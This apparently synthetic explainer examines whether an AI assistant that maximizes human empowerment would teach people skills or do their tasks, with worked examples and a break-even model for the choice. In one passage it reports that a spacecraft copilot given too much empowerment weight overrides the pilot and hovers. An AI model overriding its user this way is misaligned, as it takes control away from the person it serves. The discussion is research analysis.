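# Teaching people skills or doing their tasks: what an assistant that maximizes human empowerment would choose

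## What is an empowerment-maximizing assistant, and why must it choose between teaching and doing?

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system whose objective is to widen the range of outcomes a person can bring about. The objective does not describe what the person wants. Researchers have built small versions for simulated robots, a simulated spacecraft and code completion, and have worked out more ambitious ones in theory.

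Suppose a bookkeeper at a small charity needs spreadsheets for monthly donations, late payments and the board's budget, but can do little more than type numbers into cells. An assistant can build each spreadsheet when she asks, or spend the afternoon teaching her formulas so that she can build the next one herself. Either way, she can bring about more than she could before. Building gets her a spreadsheet within a minute, while teaching leaves her with less finished by evening but with skills she keeps even if the assistant disappears. Because lessons delay the spreadsheets, the assistant has to weigh one against the other. How it should do so under the goal of widening the range of outcomes she can bring about depends on how that range is measured and over what period.

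### Why leave the person's goal out

The more common approach to building a helpful machine is to have it work out what a person wants and then help with that. The standard formal model of this approach is the assistance game, in which the person and the machine share a reward that only the person knows, and the machine infers it from the person's actions. This inference can fail because people do not always act as the machine's model predicts, and because their true goal may not be among the candidates the machine considers.

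*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared an assistant that infers a person's goal with one that maximizes the person's empowerment. A simulated person walks across a grid toward a goal square with heavy blocks in the way, and the assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. In the harder setting, the person starts at the center with a block on each side. When the assistant inferred the goal from a list of two that included the true goal, it succeeded every time, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 50% when every square was a candidate, and to 55% when the list of two lacked the true goal. The failures had a common pattern in which the assistant pushed a block onto the goal, the person stopped beside it and waited, and the assistant learned nothing further from the waiting. The assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded in every trial, but the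 person took 4.8 steps, so inferring the goal was better when the list was short and correct.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, leave goals out for the more general reason that people's goals change and cannot be identified from behavior. Their assistant models how a person would act under each goal she might have, but it forms no belief about which goal she has now. In the bookkeeper's case, it does not need to know whether next month will bring a donor list or a budget.

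### From an animal's options to a person's

Empowerment began as an idea about what animals and robots should seek for themselves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), wanted to know what could guide an organism from moment to moment, since death is too rare and too final to provide that guidance. A bacterium benefits from seeking sugar, a chimpanzee from seeking rank, and a person from seeking money. They argued that each of these gives the organism more options. They found the same principle in the board game Othello, where players improved once they understood the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. They summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give an everyday example: most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

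In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that a robot working near people should consider their empowerment as well as its own. This would let it protect a human partner without a definition of "harm" in words. Du and colleagues then added human empowerment to the reward an assistant learns from, and tested a simplified version with real users landing a simulated spacecraft.

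In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) developed an approximation of empowerment that is easy to compute for language models. They cut human-written programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. They then trained a coding assistant to produce the longest stretch that stayed above a threshold of predictability, so that it writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. Neither figure measures what participants could write alone afterwards, and the predictable code that the assistant writes for them may be just what a beginner needs to practice.

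### Empowerment as channel capacity

The original definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Treat the person's action as the message sent and the resulting state of the world as the message received. The *mutual information* between them is the amount that someone who sees only the resulting state learns, on average, about which action the person took. Its unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. In symbols, for an action A and a resulting state S:

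MI(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before one knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward.

Suppose a person can press one of four buttons, and each opens a different door. If she presses all four equally often, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which door will open. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between button and door is 2 bits. If all four buttons open the same door, the mutual information is 0 because the outcome never varies.

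Now give her the four doors back, but let her press only the first button, out of habit. The mutual information is again 0, although she could open any door she liked. To strip out her habits, Klyubin and colleagues took the maximum over all the ways she might choose her actions:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of MI(A; S)

where p(a) is the probability with which she picks each action. This maximum is the *channel capacity*, the most information that her actions can carry into later states of the world. Where nothing happens by chance, it is simply the logarithm (base 2) of the number of distinguishable states she can reach. Chance lowers it. If each button opens either its own door or the next one along, with equal odds, the capacity is 1 bit. By using only buttons one and three she can still settle which pair of doors the open one belongs to, and no other scheme does better. The action can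 also be a sequence, such as everything she does in the next ten steps, in which case one looks at the state at the end.

Capacity measures potential because its formula takes a maximum over ways of choosing actions. As Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, the ideal way of choosing actions is used to score the situation, not to model what the person will do. Capacity also ignores goals, which can lead an assistant to choose badly. Suppose the bookkeeper can set the tint of two cells on a screen, with 256 tints for each. The screen has 65,536 distinguishable states, so it scores 16 bits. A screen that produces any one of sixteen reports she might need scores 4. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved more generally that an assistant that maximizes capacity can choose an interface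 with vast influence over things irrelevant to anyone's goals, even when another interface would let the person attain every goal she might hold.

Designers can fix the tint example by deciding that tints do not count as different states. But because the measure then depends on that decision, it is less free of assumptions about goals than it first appears.

### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham put the goals in openly. They list the goals a person might have and score how well she would do at each if she pursued it:

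I = log₂ ( C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ )

Each C is the chance that she reaches one particular goal, given how she behaves, mistakes included. In the full version, C is also smaller the longer it takes to reach the goal. The exponent ζ, usually 2, gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably.

If the four doors are the four goals and a person always presses the right button, every C is 1 and the power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as the capacity. If the labels fade and she finds the right button only eight times in ten, the sum falls to 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 and the power to about 1.36 bits. The capacity is still 2 bits because the wiring has not changed. This difference matters to whether a measure can reflect skill.

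The exponent ζ matters when outcomes depend on chance. With the unreliable wiring from before, her best chance of opening any given door is one half. At ζ = 1, the four half-chances would add up to 2, the same as two doors she can open for certain. At ζ = 2, they add up to 1, which is 0 bits, while two certain doors still give 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require only that ζ exceed 1, and they argue for 2 by symmetry. If one of k doors opens at random whatever the person does, each C is 1/k and the score at ζ = 2 is −log₂ k, the negative of the log₂ k she would have under full control. That is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't prove that people value reliability at exactly that rate.

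The formula accounts for the person's behavior, and this changes what an assistant would do. An assistant that maximizes capacity has reason to keep adding options to a menu. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would stop at some point, because a person facing a very long menu picks the wrong option too often. They model her choices with a parameter β, where a higher β means fewer mistakes, and find that the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19.

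This approach also requires a list of possible goals and a model of the person, and either can be wrong. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting some goals on the list into many variants will distort the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the two measures' scores were correlated in simulated random environments, but the measures ranked the same state highest only about half the time. They do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

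### Adding up power over time

A lesson costs something now and pays later, so a score for a single moment cannot compare it with a finished spreadsheet. One needs a total. The simplest adds up the power in each period and multiplies each further period by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

Total = I₀ + γ I₁ + γ² I₂ + γ³ I₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 per week, next week's power counts for 90% of this week's, and the week after for 81%. One extra bit of power every week, starting now and continuing forever, is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 bits. If the extra bit begins ten weeks from now, it is still worth about 3.5 bits. With γ = 0.5, the same delayed gain is worth only 0.002 bits. The nearer γ is to 1, the further ahead the assistant looks, and the more it can value teaching, which takes time to increase a person's power. The γ at which teaching breaks even depends on how much power the person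 gives up during the lesson and how much they gain afterward.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives its assistant roughly this objective, a discounted sum of a reward that rises with people's power. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper shows that a set of plausible axioms allows the plain discounted sum of power but also allows alternatives. They prefer an alternative that gives extra weight to periods of low power, because they don't want an assistant to accept a period of helplessness in exchange for one of great power. This could matter for the bookkeeper, since a month without the assistant and without skills would weigh more heavily than it does in a plain sum. However, the plain sum is easier to work with and already contains the main tension between teaching and doing.

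### With the assistant and without it

We have not yet specified whether the assistant is available when we measure a person's power. *Assisted capability* is what she can achieve with the assistant, including by asking it to act, and *unassisted competence* is what she can achieve without it.

Assisted capability needs no special treatment in the mathematics. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the assistant's behavior as part of the environment, so typing a request produces a spreadsheet just as pressing a button opens a door. Suppose the charity might need any of sixteen kinds of report, and the bookkeeper can reliably make two of them by herself. Her unassisted competence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With an assistant that builds whatever she asks for, her assisted capability is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If she asks for everything, stops making even her two reports by hand, and after half a year has forgotten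 one of them, her assisted capability is still 4 bits, but her unassisted competence has fallen to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the assistant had instead spent part of that time teaching her six more kinds, she could make eight by herself, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits, though the work would have gone more slowly on some afternoons.

Handing the reports over is an instance of *cognitive offloading*, which means using a note, a device, an AI or another external aid to reduce the mental work of a task. Forgetting how to make them is *skill atrophy*, the decline of a skill a person already has, through lack of practice. Offloading need not lead to atrophy. People write shopping lists, for example, without losing any ability they would miss. But one act of help can raise assisted capability and lower unassisted competence at once, because it spares the person work that was also her practice.

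Du and colleagues describe a physical version of the problem, in which a person wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry her. The researchers intended their method to clear the path, but they remark that the boundary between assisting people and solving tasks for them has no clear definition. Measuring empowerment doesn't define it either, because a robot that carries her wherever she points lets her reach every room that a cleared path would, for as long as the robot is there.

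Researchers disagree about whether losing a skill is a loss of empowerment. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether AI assistants support human agency, links learning to empowerment because learning helps people shape their own future, and cites the worry that handing over mental tasks will leave a less capable workforce. It gives high marks to a model that guides a student without giving away the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, centers its definition on alignment with a person's own values and counts some deskilling through technology as no loss of empowerment. By that standard, the bookkeeper who forgets her formulas may have lost nothing that matters, provided the reports still serve the ends she cares about. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant with their objective to teach people useful skills,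 but offer this as an intuition, without a formal analysis.

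## Can an empowerment measure tell that a person has gained or lost a skill?

An assistant that maximizes a score has a reason to teach a person only if the score rises when she learns, and a reason to keep her in practice only if it falls when she forgets. Channel capacity often stays the same in both cases. Goal-attainment power changes in both, but only if the assistant's model of the person allows her skill to change, and existing systems have mostly treated skill as fixed.

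### Four unlabelled buttons

This time, the four buttons that each open a different door have no labels. The person has never used them and may press only once. Teaching her means telling her which button opens which door.

Channel capacity is 2 bits before the lesson, because the door that opens reveals which button she pressed. It is still 2 bits afterward, because the wiring hasn't changed. The formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so her knowledge of the buttons doesn't affect the result. Heitzig and Potham describe capacity as the measure that fits a fully rational actor, but in this example an actor who doesn't know what the buttons do can also reach the maximum, by pressing all four equally often.

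Goal-attainment power does change. Before the lesson, whichever door she wants, she guesses and gets it one time in four. With ζ = 2, her power is

I = log₂ (4 × (1/4)²) = log₂ (4 × 1/16) = −2 bits

After the lesson she gets the door she wants every time, and her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she learns one button at a time and guesses among the rest, the score climbs in steps:

| Buttons she knows | Chance of opening the door she wants | Goal-attainment power | Channel capacity |
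|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 for every door | −2 bits | 2 bits |
| One | 1 for one door, 1/3 for the others | 0.42 bits | 2 bits |
| Two | 1 for two doors, 1/2 for the others | 1.32 bits | 2 bits |
| Three or four | 1 for every door | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Forgetting takes her back up the table, and the most expensive button to forget is the last one she still knew.

Half of the 4 bits that the full lesson is worth come from a convention. At ζ = 2, pure guessing among four goals gets the lowest possible score. If the assistant opened door one whatever she wanted, she would reach one goal for certain and never the others, and her power would be log₂ 1 = 0 bits. So an assistant that could neither teach her nor take a request would open a door of its own choosing rather than let her guess. In Heitzig and Potham's example with two tasks and two buttons, leaving the person to guess also scores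 worse than doing one of the tasks unasked.

The score also depends on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper requires every state of the world, including the present one, to satisfy at least one goal on the list, which keeps the score from going below zero. Adding the goal "all doors shut", which is already true when she walks in, gives log₂ (1 + 1/4) = 0.32 bits before the lesson and log₂ (1 + 4) = 2.32 bits after it. The lesson then adds 2 bits instead of 4. An assistant that weighs this gain against the lesson's downsides could decide differently depending on its list.

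The rule that she may press only once also matters. If opening a wrong door does no harm and she may press two different buttons, her chance of getting the right door is one half and her power is 0 bits. With four presses she is certain to get it, so she has her 2 bits without any lesson, though with some delay. Where trying things out causes little delay or harm, people can find out for themselves what a teacher would have told them.

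Now suppose an assistant stands by the doors and opens whichever one she names. Each chance is 1 again, so her power is 2 bits, the same as it would be after the lesson. Teaching and doing therefore tie, and doing scores higher if the lesson has any downside for her. Capacity doesn't favor the lesson either, since it was 2 bits before anybody helped.

The tie depends on her being able to say what she wants and on the assistant being there. If one request in four goes wrong, her power with the assistant is log₂ (4 × 0.75²) = 1.17 bits, and learning the buttons adds 0.83 bits even with the assistant present. Learning to make clearer requests would add just as much. An objective that allowed for the assistant's absence would favor the lesson.

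### When practice does add to capacity

Capacity does rise with some kinds of skill. Suppose the fault in the earlier unreliable buttons is in the person's hand, not the wiring, so that half the time she hits the button next to the one she aimed at. Practice that steadies her aim then raises the capacity from 1 bit to 2. Learning can also add a new action. Someone who learns to swim can cross a river where there is no bridge, which adds the far bank to the states she can reach.

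Both results depend on how the designer has described her actions. If her action is defined as the button she presses rather than the one she aims at, the channel no longer includes her unsteady hand, and practice adds nothing. The bookkeeper's lessons depend on the same choice. If her actions are keystrokes, she could have typed any formula on her first day, and capacity already includes every sequence of keys, so learning formulas adds 0 bits. If her actions are the things she knows how to do, such as totalling a column, each formula she learns adds an action. But then the designer has had to find out what she can do and write it into the list of actions, and the empowerment measure only counts the entries.

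This seriously limits the measure for office work. Skill in writing, programming and bookkeeping is largely knowing which keys to press, and describing a person's actions as keystrokes would miss nearly all of that knowledge.

### A score built from random actions

Exact capacity takes too long to compute for an assistant that has to train alongside a person, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute in their study of the simulated spacecraft. From each position of the craft, the computer simulates ten flights with random actions and measures how widely their end points vary. A stable craft with room around it scores much higher than one tumbling toward the ground.

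The game was Lunar Lander, in which a player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls. It could see the player's last 20 commands but not the flags, and its reward was the game's reward for landing plus the variance multiplied by 0.001. Twenty people each flew 50 games with this copilot and 50 with a second one trained without the variance term. They landed 33% of the time with the first copilot and 17% with the second. They also agreed more strongly that the first made parts of the task easier, though several said the added stability took away some of their control over left and right.

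Du and colleagues chose the weight of 0.001 after searching over values up to 10. They report that when the weight is too high, the copilot overrides the pilot, hovers, and can stop the craft from landing. One would expect this from the measure, since a craft on the ground can't move anywhere else.

This objective does not include the player's skill. The variance comes from random actions, so a beginner and an expert whose craft are in the same position get the same score. The formal model treats the player's actions as part of the rules by which the environment changes. Before working with people, each copilot trained for 500 games with a simulated pilot that repeated its previous command 85% of the time and never improved.

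Real players improve with practice, and Du and colleagues controlled for this. They gave everyone 25 practice games and varied the order of the two copilots, so that growing experience would not favor either one. This is a good way to compare copilots, but the objective did not reward the player's improvement. A copilot that kept the craft so steady that the player never learned to steady it would score no worse. The researchers report landing rates only with a copilot, so their results don't show whether this happened.

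### Scores built from what the person actually does

A natural repair is to measure the influence of the actions a person really takes. Myers, Ellis and colleagues do this in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They call the quantity *effective empowerment*:

E = expected sum over t of γᵗ × MI(Aₜ ; S⁺)

Here Aₜ is the person's action at time t, and S⁺ is a state drawn from some later moment. The mutual information is computed from how she usually acts while working with the assistant, without the maximum over action distributions that defines channel capacity.

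To estimate empowerment, the method trains neural networks to recognize which later states tend to follow from the present one. One network is given the person's current action and another is not. The assistant's reward is the difference between their predictions, which is large when knowing the person's action makes the later state much easier to identify, a sign that the action mattered.

Myers and colleagues tested this with simulated people on the grid with movable blocks, using up to ten, and on Overcooked, a cooking game for two. Once the grid had more than a few blocks, the earlier method of Du and colleagues did worse than a random assistant. In the most cramped of the three kitchens, the new method scored 91, a random assistant 69 and the earlier method 5. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although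 a different pot was nearly full.

Effective empowerment depends on how the person actually acts, which capacity does not, but it still fails to detect her new skill in the example of the unlabelled buttons. Before the lesson she presses buttons at random, so her action and the door that opens share 2 bits of information. After the lesson, if she wants each door equally often, she presses each button equally often, and the score is still 2 bits. If she only ever wants door three, she presses the same button every time and the score drops to 0, although she now always gets her door instead of one time in four. The formula measures how much her actions vary and how much that variation affects the result, but not whether the result is the one she wanted.

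Myers and colleagues prove that, with a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward a person obtains across many possible goals. The proof assumes that the goals are spread evenly and that she pursues them with a fixed degree of rationality, so it doesn't cover an assistant that could make her better at pursuing them. Their algorithm also takes her way of acting as an input. They mention a setting in which the person keeps adjusting while the assistant trains, but even there, greater skill would raise the empowerment score only where it gave her actions a larger or more varied effect.

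### Is predictable code also practice?

Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant starts from the same quantity but sets γ to 0, so it leaves out the longer future. The mutual information between a programmer's next piece of text and what follows cannot exceed the entropy of that piece. Text that a language model can predict easily has low entropy, so the programmer exerts little influence by typing it, and the assistant learns to type it for her.

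The method needs only a collection of finished programs. It is meant for text written by people, but in these experiments a language model acted as the programmer and wrote one attempted solution to each of 4,138 competition problems. The results with simulated programmers were good. In one pairing, the programmer and the assistant solved 17.6% of 554 test problems, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative.

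The programmer in this model cannot learn. The collection of programs is fixed, so what the assistant writes today does not affect what the programmer can write tomorrow, and with γ at 0 tomorrow would not count anyway. One measure that Ellis and colleagues used to compare assistants gives credit for a correct program, but reduces that credit for every word fragment the programmer had to read, and five times as steeply for every one she had to write. This is sensible for a professional who wants to finish, but for a student it penalizes the reading and writing that make up the exercise.

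Here, a language model trained on a great deal of code determines which parts of a program are predictable, but some of those parts may not be predictable to a beginner, who may need to write them to learn. For example, one of the two problems in the user study asks for a program that moves a player around a grid. Once a programmer has written the line that moves the player up by subtracting one from the row, the lines for down, left and right are almost certain. An experienced programmer would be glad to skip them, but a beginner who is not yet sure whether "up" means adding or subtracting might learn it by writing them.

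Ellis and colleagues did not test that inference, and there is some reason to doubt it. Their assistant is supposed to stop where a real decision begins, so a beginner who uses it still makes the decisions and may get through more of them in an hour. In the user study, it also made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the alternative, and its suggestions were about half as long. But the version people used was not limited to obvious code, because its training examples included any stretch of code to which the language model assigned a probability of at least one in sixteen, whereas the version in the simulations required about four in five.

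Each participant in the study spent 25 minutes on a problem alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant, and then chose between the two assistants. The study did not include a last round alone on a new problem, which would have given a first hint about learning, although half an hour of help is too short to show skill atrophy.

### A score that includes skill, tested on a person who has finished learning

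Goal-attainment power gets the button example right because it calculates a person's chances of reaching a goal from a model of how she behaves, and in the theory that behavior can improve. Heitzig and Potham use a parameter, β, that makes mistakes rarer as it rises. They let β differ between situations and between goals, and they note that this gives the assistant an incentive to steer toward situations where β is higher. With four options, her chance of picking the right one in their model is e^β / (e^β + 3). At β = 1 that is 48%, and her power is −0.15 bits. At β = 3 it is 87%, and her power is 1.6 bits. A designer who wanted an assistant to care about skill could let β rise with lessons and fall without practice. The 2026 paper leaves room for this, since people's behavior can depend on the present state, which the assistant's earlier actions helped bring about.

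Their 2025 experiment does not use this freedom. A simulated person on a small grid wants to reach a green square, but a locked door that she cannot open blocks her way. The robot doesn't know about the green square and counts every open cell as a possible goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, it learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step aside to let her pass. Nobody had rewarded it for any of these steps; it learned them because each one led to a state in which she could reach more cells.

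The training had two phases. In the first, the simulated person practiced walking to every possible goal. In the second, the program held her behavior fixed while the robot learned. So she finished learning before the robot could influence her. The phases were separate because if both learned at once, each would have to adapt to the other's changing behavior, and the training might never settle. But with her behavior fixed, the robot could neither gain by teaching her nor lose anything by letting her get out of practice. It also couldn't have taught her to use the key, because she could get past the door only if the robot opened it. The experiment is good evidence that the objective leads a robot to remove obstacles, but it has no bearing on teaching.

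Heitzig and Potham also treat the person's shortcomings as something to work around in the situations they analyze on paper. In one example from the 2026 paper, the person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and the assistant asks her once to confirm before it acts. Her error rate is a constant, so the assistant has no way to help her make fewer errors.

An example in the 2025 paper comes closer to a missing skill. A robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that a human can read, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot gives the human the switches she can read and keeps the others, because she couldn't use them and handing them over would delay the next box. It therefore ends up controlling more of the world than she does. If she could learn to read the robot's labels,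 every later box would be worth more than twice as much to her. But the robot cannot talk, so the example doesn't cover whether it would stop opening boxes to teach her.

When the robot labels a button, it commits itself to a certain response, and the person in the model takes that commitment into account from then on. Even this is not quite teaching, because she needs no time to learn the commitment and cannot forget it.

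### Teaching as an intuition

Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to teach useful skills, but they base this on intuition. Both papers list teaching alongside providing information, reducing uncertainty and moderating conflicts fairly, and neither includes even an example in which a person learns something from the assistant. They give stronger support for some other behaviors. They derive the best length of a menu and the number of times to ask for confirmation, and they prove that a robot facing a fully rational person does best to commit itself openly to what it will do.

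The intuition is sound for anything a person has to do herself. The buttons example shows that knowledge can be worth several bits, and an assistant with a model in which lessons raise β would have a reason to give them. Whether it gave the right lessons would depend on the model's accuracy. If the model overstates how well she already copes, the assistant will see no need for a lesson, and if it overstates how fast she learns, the assistant will give lessons that do not work. Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world, and they single out the parameters that describe human behavior.

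The intuition is weaker for anything the assistant can do on request, because a person who has learned the buttons and a person who has someone there to open the doors get the same empowerment score. Both papers imply this by listing "making people less dependent on the system" among the behaviors that would require an additional change to the objective. The two statements are compatible if the assistant teaches skills it cannot supply itself. For example, it might teach the bookkeeper to judge which report the charity's board needs to see, and still build every spreadsheet for her.

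## When does teaching give a person more power than doing the task?

Teaching and doing can give a person equal power at any one moment, so any advantage of teaching has to build up over time. A small model shows how the discounted sum of power compares between the two. Its figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and they show which assumptions decide the answer and how strongly.

### One lesson, one week

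The goals are the bookkeeper's sixteen kinds of report, with ζ = 2 as before, and her power is worked out afresh each week:

| Her situation that week | Reports she can be sure of getting | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant builds whatever she asks for | 16 | 4 bits |
| The assistant spends the week teaching her | 4 | 2 bits |
| The assistant is gone and she has had the lesson | 8 | 3 bits |
| The assistant is gone and she has had no lesson | 1 | 0 bits |

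Other skills would give the same figures. For instance, her power would also be 3 bits if the lesson let her attempt all sixteen reports alone and get each one right 71% of the time.

The assistant decides once, in the first week, whether to teach or to build. After a lesson it goes back to building everything she asks for, and she never forgets what she learned. Each week from then on, the assistant has a fixed chance δ, the *loss rate*, of becoming permanently unavailable. The *lesson cost* c is the power she gives up while learning, here 4 − 2 = 2 bits. The *reserve value* b is the extra power the lesson gives her in each week without the assistant, here 3 − 0 = 3 bits.

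To compare the two choices, take some later week, t weeks after the first. The assistant is still there with probability (1−δ)ᵗ. If it is, she has 4 bits whether or not she had the lesson, and the week makes no difference. If it is gone, which has probability 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ, the lesson is worth b. Multiplying each week by its discount and adding up gives

Teaching − doing = −c + b × [ γ(1 − (1−δ)) + γ²(1 − (1−δ)²) + γ³(1 − (1−δ)³) + … ]

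The bracket is the difference between two geometric series, one with ratio γ and one with ratio γ(1−δ):

Teaching − doing = −c + b × [ γ/(1−γ) − γ(1−δ)/(1−γ(1−δ)) ]

Over a common denominator, everything in the numerator cancels except γδ:

Teaching − doing = −c + bγδ / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ))]

The fraction multiplying b is the discounted number of weeks she can expect to spend without the assistant. With γ = 0.9 and a loss rate of 1% a week, it is about 0.83 weeks. At 3 bits a week, that is worth 2.48 bits, so teaching gives her 0.48 bits more power than doing the task. With a loss rate of 0.5%, it is worth only 1.29 bits, and teaching gives her 0.71 bits less than doing the task.

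The benefit of the lesson comes slowly. At a 1% loss rate, the first week after the lesson adds 0.03 bits, because the assistant is almost certainly still there. The weekly gain rises to about 0.10 bits in the ninth week and then shrinks, as the discount on later weeks begins to outweigh the growing chance that she is on her own.

### The break-even loss rate

Setting the difference to zero and solving for δ gives the loss rate at which the two choices tie:

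δ* = c(1−γ)² / ( γ[b − c(1−γ)] )

Above this rate the assistant should teach, and below it the assistant should build the reports. With c = 2 and b = 3:

| Discount factor per week | Break-even loss rate per week |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 50% |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.8% |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.007% |

A 0.8% weekly chance of losing the assistant adds up to about one in three over a year, which is a lot for office software but not absurd for a product from a young company. At γ = 0.99, a chance of about one in 280 over a year is enough to justify the lesson. At γ = 0.5, the chance would have to be 50% every week. Below γ = 0.4, the lesson isn't justified even if the assistant is certain to be gone next week.

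The threshold falls so quickly because a longer horizon leaves both more time for a loss to happen and more time afterward when she is alone and can use the skill. For small loss rates, the threshold is roughly (c/b) × (1−γ)²/γ, so doubling the horizon cuts it to about a quarter.

The same effect appears without discounting, when the assistant counts every week equally up to some final week. With a 1% loss rate, teaching gives the person more power than doing the task once the horizon reaches 13 weeks, including the week of the lesson. Cutting the loss rate to 0.1% only about triples the required horizon, to 38 weeks.

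Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) analyze a similar decision for employers in *Managing the Human Fallback*. They model a firm whose AI does a task better than its worker but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do it alone. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker, which lowers output now but builds the worker's skill. If the firm looks ahead only one period, it routes nothing through a worker who is less productive than the AI. A firm that looks ahead two periods may give such a worker some of the work in the first period, but only to have a fallback, and it aims for less skill the more reliable the AI is. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that maximizes human empowerment, but the numbers don't, because their AI comes back after a failure and their firm pays higher wages for higher skill.

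Two of their other results also hold for the bookkeeper. One is that the AI's future quality doesn't affect how much the firm invests, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is not working. A better assistant next month would help the bookkeeper equally with or without the lesson, so it wouldn't change the comparison. A better assistant this week does matter, because she then loses more options during the lesson. If it could build 32 kinds of report instead of 16, and the lesson week still left her with four, c would rise to 3 bits and the threshold at γ = 0.9 to 1.2%.

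Singh and colleagues also find that the firm invests most in its least skilled workers. In their model this comes from how wages and learning work, while here it follows from the logarithm. Going from one report to eight adds 3 bits, but adding another seven, to reach fifteen, adds only 0.9. An otherwise identical lesson that takes a person from eight reports to fifteen needs a loss rate of 3.1% at γ = 0.9. An assistant with this objective therefore has a strong reason to teach a person who has almost no skill, and much less reason to make a competent person expert.

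### An assistant that never goes away

If δ = 0, the second term of the formula disappears and the difference is −c, so teaching loses by 2 bits at every discount factor γ. Looking further ahead doesn't make up this loss, because the bookkeeper gets all sixteen reports in the later weeks with or without the lesson.

In this model, a far-sighted assistant that is always available has no more reason to teach than a short-sighted one, contrary to what one might expect. Patience only multiplies the value of a return that already exists, and teaching brings no return if the assistant can always do the task. An assistant that assumes it is permanent would keep building a person's reports for decades while she forgot how to make them, and its score would not fall. Heitzig and Potham would guard against this dependence by adding a loss rate to the assistant's model of the world. The right rate and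 the effect of temporary outages depend on the assistant's availability, not its patience.

A longer horizon changes how much the choice matters. The total from being served forever is 4/(1−γ), or 40 bits at γ = 0.9 and 400 bits at γ = 0.99. A lesson that uses up 2 bits reduces the first total by 5% and the second by 0.5%. By its own measure, then, a far-sighted assistant does little harm if it teaches by mistake, but a great deal if it fails to teach and then disappears.

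### Skill that makes the joint work better

The result for δ = 0 depends on the lesson being useless while the assistant is around. Suppose instead that the skill adds k bits to her power in every week that they work together. Then, with an assistant that never leaves,

Teaching − doing = −c + kγ/(1−γ)

and teaching wins if k exceeds c(1−γ)/γ. That is 2 bits at γ = 0.5, 0.22 bits at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 bits at γ = 0.99. Now patience does favor teaching, because there is something to collect every week.

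In the basic model she gets all sixteen reports for certain, so nothing she learns can increase her power. Suppose instead that one request in ten goes wrong because she describes what she needs badly. Her power with the assistant is then log₂(16 × 0.9²) = 3.7 bits, and a lesson in asking clearly restores the missing 0.3 bits. If giving the lesson still means forgoing 2 bits, it is worth giving at γ = 0.9. If only one request in twenty goes wrong, the lesson adds 0.15 bits a week and is not worth giving.

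How large k is depends on the work. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) split an AI tool's contribution to output into a part that is the same for every user and a part that grows with the user's skill. The first part dominates in their example of template-based report drafting, where a senior partner gets only slightly more from the tool than a first-year associate. In client strategy work, the tool provides little by itself, and a veteran consultant who knows what to ask gets much more from it. When a person hands over a task completely, her skill affects the output only through the second part, which corresponds to k and is probably small for the bookkeeper's spreadsheets.

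Their AI is always available, yet in the simplest case they analyze, where the tool gives everyone the same boost, a more patient decision-maker uses it less. In that case a worker's skill keeps adding to output however much she uses the tool, so skill is worth more to someone who gives future output more weight. A less patient decision-maker will adopt a wider range of tools that lower output in the long run.

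The evidence is mixed on who gains most from AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites studies of customer support, programming and writing in which less skilled people benefited more. It also cites a university debating competition and a study of mathematics learning in which more able people benefited more. In the debating competition, this was because they made better use of the information the AI gave them. The paper's own model allows skill and AI assistance either to add together or to multiply, so that either is useless without the other.

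The first group of studies is consistent with k being above zero. If AI helps beginners more than experts, it narrows the gap between them, but the expert may still be ahead. A lesson that moves someone part of the way from beginner to expert could then add a few tenths of a bit, which is enough at γ = 0.9.

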